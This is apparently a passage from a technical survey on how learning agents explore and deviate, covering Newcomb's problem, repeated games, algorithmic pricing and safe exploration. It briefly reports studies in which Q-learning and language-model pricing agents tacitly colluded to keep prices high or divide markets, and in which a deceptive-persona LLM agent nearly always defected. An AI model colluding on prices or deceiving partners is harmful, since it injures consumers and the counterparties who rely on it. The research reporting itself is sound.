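Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. When the player chooses in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always yields more. On this view, two-boxing is the rational act, and the learner is right to value it 5 higher than one-boxing.

One-boxers object that they end up richer. Lewis (1981), defending two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, similarly distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer in a dialogue concludes that rational people create more wealth in the long run, even if they don't end up with more. In Bell and colleagues'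 version, two-boxing adds 5 to whatever was already on offer, so a committed one-boxer is richer only because the predictor offers more to begin with.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends one-boxing, accepts that someone could design a problem to reward a bad decision rule, such as picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who will predictably take one box, however they reach that decision, so it punishes two-boxing rather than rationality. Lewis calls the dispute a standoff. He had hoped to show that, on any theory of rationality, a good enough predictor could reward irrational choices, but he found that the one-boxers' theory is an exception. On that theory, a convincing promise of a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational.

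Developers don't have to settle this dispute. They choose a policy before other people react to it, so their choice causes the reaction, and causal decision theory takes that into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a similar compromise, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends two-boxing in realistic cases but notes that thinking about the problem beforehand might influence the prediction. It also stipulates that the player has no reason to affect predictions in later rounds, but a deployed agent that meets the same drivers or customers every week has one.

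Sjölander (2026), in *A Causal Modeling Perspective on Decision Theory*, considers a policy-maker who can decide which rule everyone follows. Let $x$ be the sum in the transparent box and $z$ the sum that may be in the opaque one. Let $\Delta$ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if the player follows a two-boxing rule instead of a one-boxing rule. The one-boxing rule earns more on average if

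$$\Delta>\frac{x}{z}.$$

With Nozick's payoffs, the one-boxing rule is better if $\Delta$ exceeds 0.001. In Bell and colleagues' version, $\Delta$ has to exceed 0.5, and it is 1 because the predictor knows the policy exactly. If the rule had no effect on the prediction, the two-boxing rule would be better. A developer therefore needs to know how strongly a change of policy would affect other people's expectations, and the agent's random deviations don't show this.

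Neal makes an exception for near-perfect predictors, which would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, the player can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. Their choice may then cause the prediction, which makes one-boxing the right choice under causal decision theory. No one can currently simulate a human player this way, but anyone with a copy of a software agent can predict its choice by running the copy.

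### Exploring in ways that others can predict

If random deviations mislead because nobody expects them, one remedy is to let others predict them. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knew in advance when the agent would explore and what it would do. In those rounds, one-boxing would earn 10 and two-boxing would earn 5, so the agent would learn to one-box, the better policy.

Demski points out a problem with this idea in *Predictable Exploration*. If the agent can predict its own exploration, it knows which action it will take and may have no sound basis for judging the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that knows when it isn't exploring may treat exploration as a separate case and fail to apply what it learns there to its other decisions. The exploration therefore has to be predictable to the agent's counterparts but not to the agent itself.

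The second problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who sees that the agent is about to cooperate can safely defect, so the agent would learn that cooperating leads to a bad outcome. In Death in Damascus, an agent that explored predictably would learn that it is certain to die in either city, and would never find out that choosing between them at random gives it a chance of surviving.

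For the second problem, Demski proposes exploring whole policies instead of actions. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. A partner who becomes ten percentage points more likely to cooperate then loses 0.1 on average and gains 0.3 from NicerBot's matching increase. If the partner can see that the agent is trying out NicerBot, the partner does better by cooperating, and the agent learns that this policy works well. Two NicerBots would also cooperate with each other.

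Demski notes that some kinds of learning agent would defect against NicerBot anyway. A shrewder partner might defect until the agent tried an even more generous policy. The partner would be teaching the agent which policy to adopt by choosing when to cooperate.

To address the first problem, Demski proposes that the agent choose its policy early in its reasoning. The proposal uses a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them the longer it computes. At this early stage, the agent can't yet predict whether it will explore, but counterparts that compute for longer can. The agent later applies the chosen policy using its more developed beliefs.

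This gives control to a less capable version of the agent, and Demski has no clear criterion for how early is too early. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out another difficulty. By the time the later stage runs, it may know that the agent isn't exploring. Some actions then have a probability of zero, and the agent again has no sound way to evaluate them. It could rely on the early stage's probabilities instead, but it would then be ignoring useful information it has learned since.

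### Comparing whole policies

An agent that already knows how its counterparts react can calculate the value of each policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't assign meaningful probabilities to everything they are unsure about. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the world, evaluates each policy under the model least favourable to it, and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

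In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ expects one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$, so the policy earns on average

$$10\big[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p).$$

This increases with $p$ if $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it, which is the best policy in each case. The threshold also follows from Sjölander's condition, since $\Delta$ is $2\alpha-1$ and $x/z$ is 0.1. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, the threshold would be 0.75.

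This experiment involved no learning, however. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and any program that calculated each policy's average reward from the same information would have made the same choices. A car company, by contrast, doesn't know in advance how often people will cut in front of its cars.

Preparing for the worst case can also prevent learning. In another test, the agent knew only that the first option would give a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second would do so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities might change at every step. It always chose the second option, and would have done so however often the first had given a reward. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary might be making the first option look attractive. In a further experiment the agent did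 learn, but its caution hurt its performance when the danger it guarded against was rare. When only 1% of the simulated worlds contained a trap, its median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that knew how rare traps were.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, present a method that doesn't need to know in advance how the environment will react to a policy. It compares the total return of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better one. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing 40% of the time earns 7 and one-boxing 60% of the time earns 8. Comparing these returns correctly leads to more one-boxing, even though two-boxing looks better within each policy.

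Chen and Huang prove that their method gets close to the optimal policy with a reasonable amount of computation. The proof requires the environment to change smoothly with the policy and every situation to come up often enough. The method also adds a reward for randomness, which the proof requires to be strong enough to outweigh the environment's reaction to the policy.

The effects of small steps are also hard to measure on live users. If the shop raised its refund rate from 1% to 5%, satisfaction would fall by only 0.4 percentage points once customers had adjusted. Even if customers' responses were independent, the shop would need about 120,000 conversations at each rate to measure that difference with a standard error of 0.2 points.

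### Switching a whole region or period

A company can test larger changes by assigning whole regions to different policies, or by alternating between policies everywhere for weeks or months at a time, which experimenters call a switchback. The car company could have all its cars in some cities drive more assertively for several months. Other drivers there would learn to expect it, and the company could then compare accidents and travel times between cities. These experiments randomise the policy instead of the individual act, but several things can go wrong with them.

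The periods must be long enough for people to react. Suppose the shop alternates each week between offering everyone store credit and offering everyone a refund, but customers take months to change their expectations, so they respond to the average refund rate of 50%. According to the table at the start of this section, 50% would then be satisfied in the store credit weeks and 60% in the refund weeks. Refunds would look ten points better, although a permanent switch to them would lower satisfaction from 60% to 50%. The shop would get the right answer if each period lasted a year and it left the first few months of each out of the comparison.

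Regions must also be separate enough. Suppose half the regions get refunds and half get store credit, but customers base their expectations half on their own region and half on the whole country. Customers in the refund regions will expect a refund rate of 75%, and those in the store-credit regions will expect 25%. Satisfaction will be 55% in both, so the experiment will find no difference between the two policies. A delivery firm with local customers might avoid this problem, but an online shop whose customers all read the same reviews probably couldn't.

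Even when regions are separate, precision depends mainly on how many there are. If regional satisfaction rates vary by about 4 percentage points for other reasons, a comparison of ten regions with ten others has a standard error of 1.8 points, however many conversations each region contributes. That is precise enough to detect a ten-point fall but not a change of one or two points. Using more regions would improve precision, and so would comparing each region with its own earlier results.

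People may also react differently to a policy they know is temporary. If other drivers know the cars will go back to driving carefully in June, some may not change their habits. Mandal's analysis assumes that the environment responds to whichever policy the agent has drawn, not to the mixture as a whole. That assumption may fail if those dealing with the agent know about the experiment and care what the agent will do afterwards.

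The shop can more easily check whether customers react to its policy at all, by comparing how satisfied they are with the same offer at different refund rates. In the example, store credit satisfies 59.8% of customers when refunds are rare and 50% when half of customers get them. With 10,000 conversations at each rate, the standard error of that difference would be just under one point. The shop might already have this data from an earlier policy change, but it would have to rule out other explanations, such as a change in its prices or its customers.

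## What other agents infer from a deviation

In the last example, customers reacted to how often the agent gives refunds. But customers, rivals and other agents outside the shop see only the agent's individual actions, not its policy, so they have to judge whether an unusual action was an accident or a sign of what the agent will do from now on. Copies of the agent have an easier task, because they share its policy and only need to know how the action turned out.

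### Copies that pool their records

A company can run many copies of one agent at once. If 100 copies of the support agent each handle 100 conversations a day and share a log, they record about 100 refunds a day, as many as one copy would record in 100 days. After one day, the standard error of the satisfaction rate for refunds is 0.046.

The copies gain this much only if they make their random choices independently. Suppose they all start the day with the same random seed, which alone determines which conversation gets a refund. They might then all give a refund in their 37th conversation, at about eleven in the morning. If satisfaction with refunds varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, perhaps because of courier delays, the standard error is 0.11, and the 100 refunds give only as much information as about 18 independent ones. Giving each copy its own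 seed solves this.

The copies' situations also have to be comparable. A copy that sells furniture may learn little from refunds for late flowers. Even among copies that sell the same goods, one may offer refunds far more often than the others because of a note in its memory that favours them. A shared log therefore also needs to record which copy made each offer.

Other parties can pool their observations too. A supplier that knows it is dealing with 100 copies of one agent can treat any copy's action as evidence about all of them. If one copy breaks an agreement, the supplier may stop trusting the other 99.

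### Accident or intention?

Suppose an agent trades with a partner every week. Each can cooperate by delivering what it promised, or defect by delivering less. The partner gives a probability of 1% to "this agent always defects" and 99% to "it means to cooperate but slips 1% of the time". After one defection, Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of

$$\frac{0.01\times1}{0.01\times1+0.99\times0.01}=0.503.$$

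After two defections in a row, the probability is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.01^2}=0.990.$$

Each defection multiplies the odds by 100, because it is certain under the first hypothesis and has a 1% chance under the second. A reliable agent therefore loses more trust from a single slip. One defection would raise the partner's suspicion to 91% if it believed that slips happened only 0.1% of the time, but to only 9% if it expected them 10% of the time.

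If the agent has ever deliberately cooperated, "always defects" can't be true. A partner that has seen a long record of cooperation might instead suspect that the agent now defects half the time. If the partner initially gives this a 1% probability, one defection raises it to 34%, and the agent must then cooperate six times in a row to bring it back below 1%.

The calculation also assumes that slips are independent, but a bug may cause several in a row. If one slip made another 50% likely the following week, two defections would raise the probability of "always defects" to 67% instead of 99%.

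The timing of a defection can help show whether it was an accident. Suppose defecting is very profitable in one week out of ten. A random slip has a 10% chance of falling in that week, while a cheat would wait for it. If an agent's only defection in ten weeks falls in the profitable one, the timing alone multiplies the odds that it was cheating by ten. Compensation also helps show that a defection was an accident, because an agent that returns what it gained doesn't profit from defecting.

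If exploration code caused the defection, the agent can prove it. Before trading starts, the agent gives its partner its exploration rule and a cryptographic fingerprint of its random seed. The partner can't work out the seed from the fingerprint, so it can't predict the deviations. When the agent later reveals the seed, the partner can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and that the rule, run with that seed, produces a defection that week.

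### Trembling hands

Game theorists use accidental deviations to test whether a threat is credible. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose a shop's agent can offer a customer either a refund, worth 1 to the shop and 2 to the customer, or store credit, worth 2 to the shop and 1 to the customer. If the customer refuses the credit and walks out, both get nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, the agent always offers a refund because the customer would walk out if offered credit. The customer loses nothing by making this threat, since the agent never offers credit. But if the agent offered credit by mistake 1% of the time, a customer who walked out would lose 1 each time, and would do better to accept.

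Selten (1975) based a definition on this idea in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. In a perturbed version of a game, every player makes every possible move with at least some tiny probability, as if their hand trembled. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed versions as the trembles shrink to zero.

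Selten's earlier concept, which he renamed subgame perfection, already rules out the customer's threat because it requires players to act sensibly even in parts of the game they never reach. The newer definition is stricter. Suppose two agents choose $a$ or $b$ at the same time, and each gets 1 if both choose $a$ and nothing otherwise. If both choose $b$, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium and is also subgame perfect. But if the other agent might choose $a$ by mistake, $a$ is the better choice. Selten proves that every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

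In this theory, a tremble doesn't change what others expect the player to do next. A customer who gets store credit by accident still expects a refund next time. The suspicious trading partner doesn't know whether a deviation was a mistake, so deviating can harm an agent far more in practice than in a model where everyone knows it was one.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Now suppose customers would happily accept store credit, but the shop believes they would walk out. It always offers refunds, so it never discovers its mistake. A few offers of store credit would correct its belief. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) studies situations like this one, in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Players can still be wrong about how others would respond to a deviation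 (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999, *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*).

Pooling experience across copies helps here too. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) distinguishes two versions of self-confirming equilibrium. In one, all agents in the same role share the same beliefs, and in two-player games this leads to the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium. In the other, agents in the same role can hold different beliefs if their own actions have shown them different parts of the game, which allows further departures from Nash equilibrium. Copies with separate memories are like the second case. One copy may know that customers accept store credit, while another that has only offered refunds still believes they don't.

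The amount of experimentation needed to correct false beliefs depends on which part of the game the beliefs are about. According to Fudenberg and Levine, outcomes that are not Nash equilibria can't persist if players try every action infinitely often in the situations that normally arise. For stricter kinds of equilibrium, players must also experiment infinitely often in situations that arise only after someone deviates.

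Suppose each player experiments with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. A player who moves in every round will experiment about 14 times in the first million rounds, and the total keeps growing without limit:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac1t=\infty.$$

If a second player gets to move only when the first one experiments, the second player's experiments have a probability of $1/t^2$ per round. On average, that adds up to fewer than two experiments, however long the game lasts:

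$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac1{t^2}\approx1.64.$$

If both players instead experimented independently at a constant rate of 1%, they would both experiment in the same round about once every 10,000 rounds, so the total number of such rounds would keep growing.

These rates are assumptions, and a self-interested player may not want to experiment that much. In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, also from 1993, Levine and Fudenberg consider players with limited lifetimes who meet random opponents and see only what happens in their own matches. If lifetimes are long and players are very patient, their behaviour approximates a Nash equilibrium. Patience matters because a player who experiments sacrifices something now for a benefit that comes only later.

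Even patient players can keep some false beliefs. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) illustrates this with the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into a river. Those who drowned were considered guilty, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. If people instead believed that lightning strikes criminals, young people would commit a few crimes, see that they weren't struck and lose their fear. The belief that the river spares the innocent is harder to disprove, because somebody would have to test it by making a false accusation. People can make accusations only after a crime, and crimes are rare because the law deters them. An accuser who learned the truth would seldom have a chance to use it, so the experiment isn't worth the risk.

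### One slip in a repeated game

Partners who meet repeatedly can respond to each other's mistakes. *Is it Accidental or Intentional* (Au and Nau, 2006) defines the noisy prisoner's dilemma, in which a player sometimes defects by accident when meaning to cooperate, or cooperates when meaning to defect. Suppose again that a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 3, so each earns 2 per round when both cooperate.

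Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after, and they keep alternating. Each now earns 3 in one round and loses 1 in the next, an average of 1. Only another slip can end the alternation, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time, however rare slips are.

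Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. The table assumes that both players slip 1% of the time.

| Chance of forgiving a defection | Cooperation between two such players | Average payoff to each | Payoff to an opponent who always tries to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 92% | 1.83 | 0.34 |
| 33% | 97% | 1.94 | 1.02 |
| 67% | 99% | 1.97 | 1.99 |
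| 100% (always cooperates) | 99% | 1.98 | 2.96 |

A little forgiveness recovers most of the loss, but a player who forgives two-thirds of defections makes it slightly more profitable to defect than to cooperate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives a similar limit for games in which players take turns. Let $c$ be the cost of cooperating, $b$ the benefit to the other player and $\varepsilon$ the error rate. If a player has cooperated and the other defects, a strategy that sustains cooperation in equilibrium can forgive with a probability of at most

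$$1-\frac{c}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,b},$$

or 66% here. Such strategies exist only if $\varepsilon$ is below $\tfrac12(1-c/b)$, which is one-third with these payoffs.

Other strategies can also recover from a slip. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single slip has no effect. Forgiver, as *The Condition for Generous Trust* describes it, retaliates and then immediately stops, whatever the other player does. A contrite player accepts retaliation for its own slip without hitting back, so the exchange ends after one round. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generosity works very well against players who haven't adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. An agent can be contrite only if it knows it slipped, which is another reason to record which choices were random or mistaken.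 *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that noise will inevitably turn grim trigger, which never forgives, into a player that always defects.

Language-model agents can also explain themselves in words. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), an agent with a neutral persona behaved much like an unforgiving version of tit-for-tat when it couldn't send messages. After both sides had defected, it cooperated again with probability 0.09, which rose to 0.22 when the agents could exchange messages. If the chance was the same in every round, the average wait for a cooperative move fell from 11 rounds to between four and five. The study attributes the change to honest messages, which let a partner treat an occasional defection as noise. An agent with a deceptive persona nearly always defected with or without messages, so messages helped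 only because the other agents did what they said they would.

Actions can have a similar effect. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a quantity, and a larger quantity reduced the other's profit. Their combined profit was highest when each chose 3.75, while the Nash equilibrium was 5 each. The researchers made the first agent choose 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and the second responded with 5. They then made the first agent choose only 2.5, as a kind of apology, and the second went back to 3.75. This was a single test with a generous apology. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, for language models as well as people.

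### Pricing programs and the forced price cut

Competing firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement if each expects the other to punish a price cut. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could learn to do this by trial and error. They simulated two firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. The programs could not communicate. Each chose among 15 prices based only on the last price each firm had charged, giving 225 possible situations. They chose at random at first, then did so less and less often. Each of the 1,000 sessions normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

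On average, profits rose 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, typically by about 13%, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profits of the firm that made it, usually by 3% to 4%.

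Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a strategy of punishment followed by forgiveness. They never observed grim trigger, and their explanation is that one program would eventually have cut its price by chance while exploring, which would have trapped both in a price war. They also found that programs with no memory, which can't punish price cuts, earned only modest extra profits. When the forced cut was small, both programs next cut their prices even further, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point.

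Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of such programs, switched off learning and found the same response to a price cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same long-run prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. The programs also failed to respond sensibly to a rival that really did punish undercutting. Against one that would keep its price high until undercut and then charge a low price forever, 77% undercut it within four periods.

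A trigger strategy may punish price rises too, so the strongest evidence against the punishment theory is about profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but that the best possible plan against each rival's fixed strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. They think prices stayed high because "deviation is never tried", and suggest that the result is a self-confirming equilibrium.

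The two studies agree about the price war but disagree about whether it deters cheating. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions, both programs played a best response in the situations that normally arose, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this calculation covers one-step improvements, while theirs covers whole plans. They also trained most of their programs for a fixed time instead of waiting for strategies to settle. With the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan was still 10.4%, but they tested only five pairs this way.

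Theory allows for both explanations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning programs keep prices high without punishment, and others under which they do so with a grim trigger. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion. But more exploration doesn't always improve learning. Calvano and colleagues note that one program's experiments can make it harder for its rival to learn, because they are noise to the rival.

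Also, a program that had seemed to punish price cuts had mostly learned how to behave with one particular rival. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had learned with different partners, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse, but prices partly recovered as the programs kept learning.

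*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the need for long training in a particular market as a practical barrier for Q-learning. Language-model agents don't face this barrier. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms run by language models with persistent memory divided markets among themselves without communicating. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that studies of pricing algorithms typically use identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms use different models, prompts and information. Two copies of one model may interpret a price cut the same way because they are copies, while a different model might take it for a mistake, a clearance sale or the start of a price war.

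## How much to deviate, and among which actions

So far, the support agent's 1% refund rate has been an accident of sampling. If exploration code randomly picks the action instead, the shop can choose the rate. It then has to weigh what the refunds may cost now against what it could gain from what it learns.

### What a trial costs and what it can gain

Suppose the shop knows that store credit satisfies 60% of customers, but not whether refunds satisfy 50% or 70%. It offers refunds to 100 customers, and if more than 60 are satisfied, it offers refunds to everyone in the next 10,000 conversations. Compared with offering only store credit, the trial satisfies about 10 fewer customers if refunds are worse. If refunds are better, the trial satisfies about 10 more, and switching to refunds afterward satisfies about another 1,000.

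A sample of 100 leads to the wrong decision about 2% of the time, whichever rate is true. Allowing for these mistakes, the plan on average gains 989 satisfied customers if refunds are better and loses 28 if they are worse. So the trial is worthwhile if the shop thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that refunds are better.

A larger trial makes mistakes rarer, but it costs more if refunds are probably worse. The table assumes a 10% chance that they are better.

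| Refunds in the trial | Average gain in satisfied customers |
|---|---|
| 30 | −9 |
| 100 | 74 |
| 200 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 20 |

With 30 refunds, the shop switches to a worse offer too often, although it could avoid this by requiring stronger evidence before switching. Refunds beyond about 200 rarely change the decision, and each one reduces the number of satisfied customers by an average of 0.08.

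Suppose each refund in the trial also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss as bad as 10,000 dissatisfied customers, perhaps because it exposes a flaw in the payment system. The 100 refunds have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one such loss, and the expected loss is equivalent to 1,000 dissatisfied customers. If refunds are worse, the plan's loss rises from 28 to about 1,030. If they are better, the gain of 989 becomes a loss of 11, so the trial isn't worthwhile in either case.

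The answer now depends on how long the shop will use the result. Over the next 100,000 conversations, the trial would be worth running if the chance that refunds are better exceeded about 12%. The answer also depends on whether the risk ends with the trial. If every refund carried the same risk, 10,000 refunds would cause ten such losses on average, and switching to refunds would be a mistake however much customers liked them.

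The trial is a poor way to measure this danger, because about 90% of trials with 100 refunds would show no disaster. The shop would need about 3,000 refunds without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 1,000. It therefore has to estimate the risk in some other way or limit the damage beforehand. If a daily cap on refunds reduced the possible loss to the equivalent of 100 customers, the expected loss over the trial would fall from the equivalent of 1,000 customers to 10.

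### Choosing which actions to log

With more than two actions, the shop must also decide how to divide its trials among them. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* looks for the propensities that make a later inverse propensity estimate most accurate when rewards are 0 or 1. Only successes add to the estimate, each by its full weight, so actions that often succeed cause large errors if the log seldom contains them. The log should favour high-reward actions, but it must also cover the actions that the target policy takes, which may be different.

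If the designer knows the target policy $\pi_1$ and the average reward $q$ of each action, the best logging policy is

$$\pi_0^*(a)=\frac{\pi_1(a)\sqrt{q(a)}}{\sum_b \pi_1(b)\sqrt{q(b)}}.$$

Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. To evaluate a target policy that takes the better action 90% of the time, the agent should take that action 96% of the time while collecting data. If the target policy takes the better action only 10% of the time, the agent should take it 25% of the time. The resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from running the target policy, and the agent earns at least as much reward during data collection.

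The formula doesn't help a shop that wants to know what would happen if it always offered refunds, because the best log for evaluating a one-action policy contains only that action. For a policy that offers refunds half the time, the formula gives a refund rate of 52% in the log. With the agent's usual refund rate of 1%, the log would need about 76 times as many conversations to evaluate that policy equally well with plain weighting.

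The formula depends on rewards that the designer doesn't fully know before the trial, so in practice it has to use estimates. If these are noisy enough, the resulting log can be worse than one collected by running the target policy. The paper reduces this problem by moving each estimate towards the average for all actions in that situation, and it moves noisier estimates further.

If the designer knows the target policy but nothing about the rewards, running the target policy gives the smallest worst-case error. If the designer knows neither, the best way to collect a log that covers every action is to choose actions uniformly at random, because the later target policy might always take whichever action the log contains least often. With many actions, however, choosing uniformly exposes users to a lot of bad actions.

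Exploring uniformly can also waste data. In one simulation with 10,000 actions, the target policy chose equally among the ten best. A log of 1,000 records, drawn from the ten actions with the highest estimated rewards, matched the accuracy of 100,000 records drawn uniformly from all actions. Only one uniform record in 1,000 contains an action that the target policy would take, and even the best actions succeeded only about 10% of the time, so an estimate from 1,000 uniform records would usually be zero. The smaller log has this advantage only if the reward estimates are good, because it has to contain the actions that the target policy takes.

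The paper also tests three simple "soft-greedy" rules, which favour actions with high predicted rewards without always taking the best one:

- Top-$k$ chooses equally among the $k$ actions with the highest predictions.
- Softmax gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\hat q(a)}$, where $\hat q$ is the predicted reward.
- The power rule uses $\hat q(a)^d$ instead.

Larger values of $\alpha$ and $d$ make the choice greedier. In simulations where the target policy used the 200 best actions, the best $k$ for top-$k$ was 181 with 1,000 records and 249 with 100,000. The power rule did nearly as well with a $d$ of about 0.9, but the squared error of softmax was roughly 50 times that of top-$k$. The paper therefore suggests setting $k$ near the number of actions the target policy uses, and being less greedy when the target is unknown.

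Top-$k$ is somewhat biased because it leaves some actions out. But the paper proves that, for one repeated situation and $n$ records, including an action reduces the squared error if its propensity is above $1/\big(q(a)(n+1)\big)$. For refunds in a log of 10,000 conversations, this threshold is 0.014%, or about 1.4 expected refunds.

### Guaranteeing a minimum performance

A company may accept a trial only if results stay close to their present level. Let $\pi_{\text{now}}$ be its current policy, $\pi_{\text{log}}$ the policy that will collect the data, and $c$ the share of its present reward that it insists on keeping. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, require

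$$V(\pi_{\text{log}};r)\ge c\,V(\pi_{\text{now}};r)\quad\text{for every possible set of average rewards }r,$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected reward. If nothing is known about the rewards, this means that $\pi_{\text{log}}(a)\ge c\,\pi_{\text{now}}(a)$ for every action. Otherwise the guarantee would fail in a world where only the neglected action ever succeeded.

A common industry practice is to add epsilon exploration to the current policy, for example with $\varepsilon$ = 5%. Zhu and Kveton show that this is safe but often inefficient. In their example, the current policy takes three actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and $c$ is 0.8. The best mixture with random choice gives the rarest action a probability of 20.5%. Their own method first multiplies every probability by 0.8, giving 8%, 24% and 48%. It then uses the remaining 20% to raise the lowest probabilities to the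 same level, which gives 26%, 26% and 48%. The rarest action therefore gets about a quarter more data than under the best random mixture, with the same guarantee.

With only two offers, both methods give the same answer. If the shop insists on keeping 95% of its current customer satisfaction, the agent can offer refunds in 5.95% of conversations. In 10,000 conversations, that means about 595 refunds instead of 100, which cuts the standard error from 0.046 to 0.019. If the shop knew from other sources that store credit satisfied 60% of customers and refunds satisfied at least 40%, it could raise the refund rate to about 16%.

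Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, let the agent change its policy as it learns. Their constraint has to hold at every moment, not just at the end of the trial:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s}\ge c\,t\,\mu_0\quad\text{for all }t.$$

Here $\mu_{a_s}$ is the average reward of the action taken in round $s$, and $\mu_0$ is the default action's average reward. The difference between the two sides is a budget. With $c=0.95$, each store credit offer adds 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03 to the shop's budget. An early refund uses up 0.57 because it might satisfy nobody, so the agent has to offer store credit 19 times for each one.

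In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm first picks the action with the highest plausible reward, which favours actions it knows little about. If a bad result from that action could make the budget negative, it takes the default action instead. Once the agent is confident that refunds satisfy at least 57% of customers, offering refunds no longer uses up the budget. If 70% of refund customers were satisfied, the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval would exceed 57% after about 50 refunds, or 1,000 conversations. Wu and colleagues use wider intervals because theirs have to be valid in every round at once.

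A simpler approach takes only the default action until the budget is large enough, then explores freely. Wu and colleagues prove that this approach multiplies the guaranteed limit on lost reward, while their method only adds to it. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an added loss of this kind in the worst case.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint to cases where the best action depends on the user. Tasks with several decisions are harder. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the default policy may not rebuild the budget at once, because earlier actions may have left the agent in a bad situation. It also notes that an agent can't learn without falling below the default at some point, and that it may still perform poorly for some time even if it meets the long-run constraint.

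None of these constraints would protect the shop from the 1-in-1,000 disaster, because they limit average losses and assume that a single refund can lose at most one satisfied customer.

### Learning without deliberate deviation

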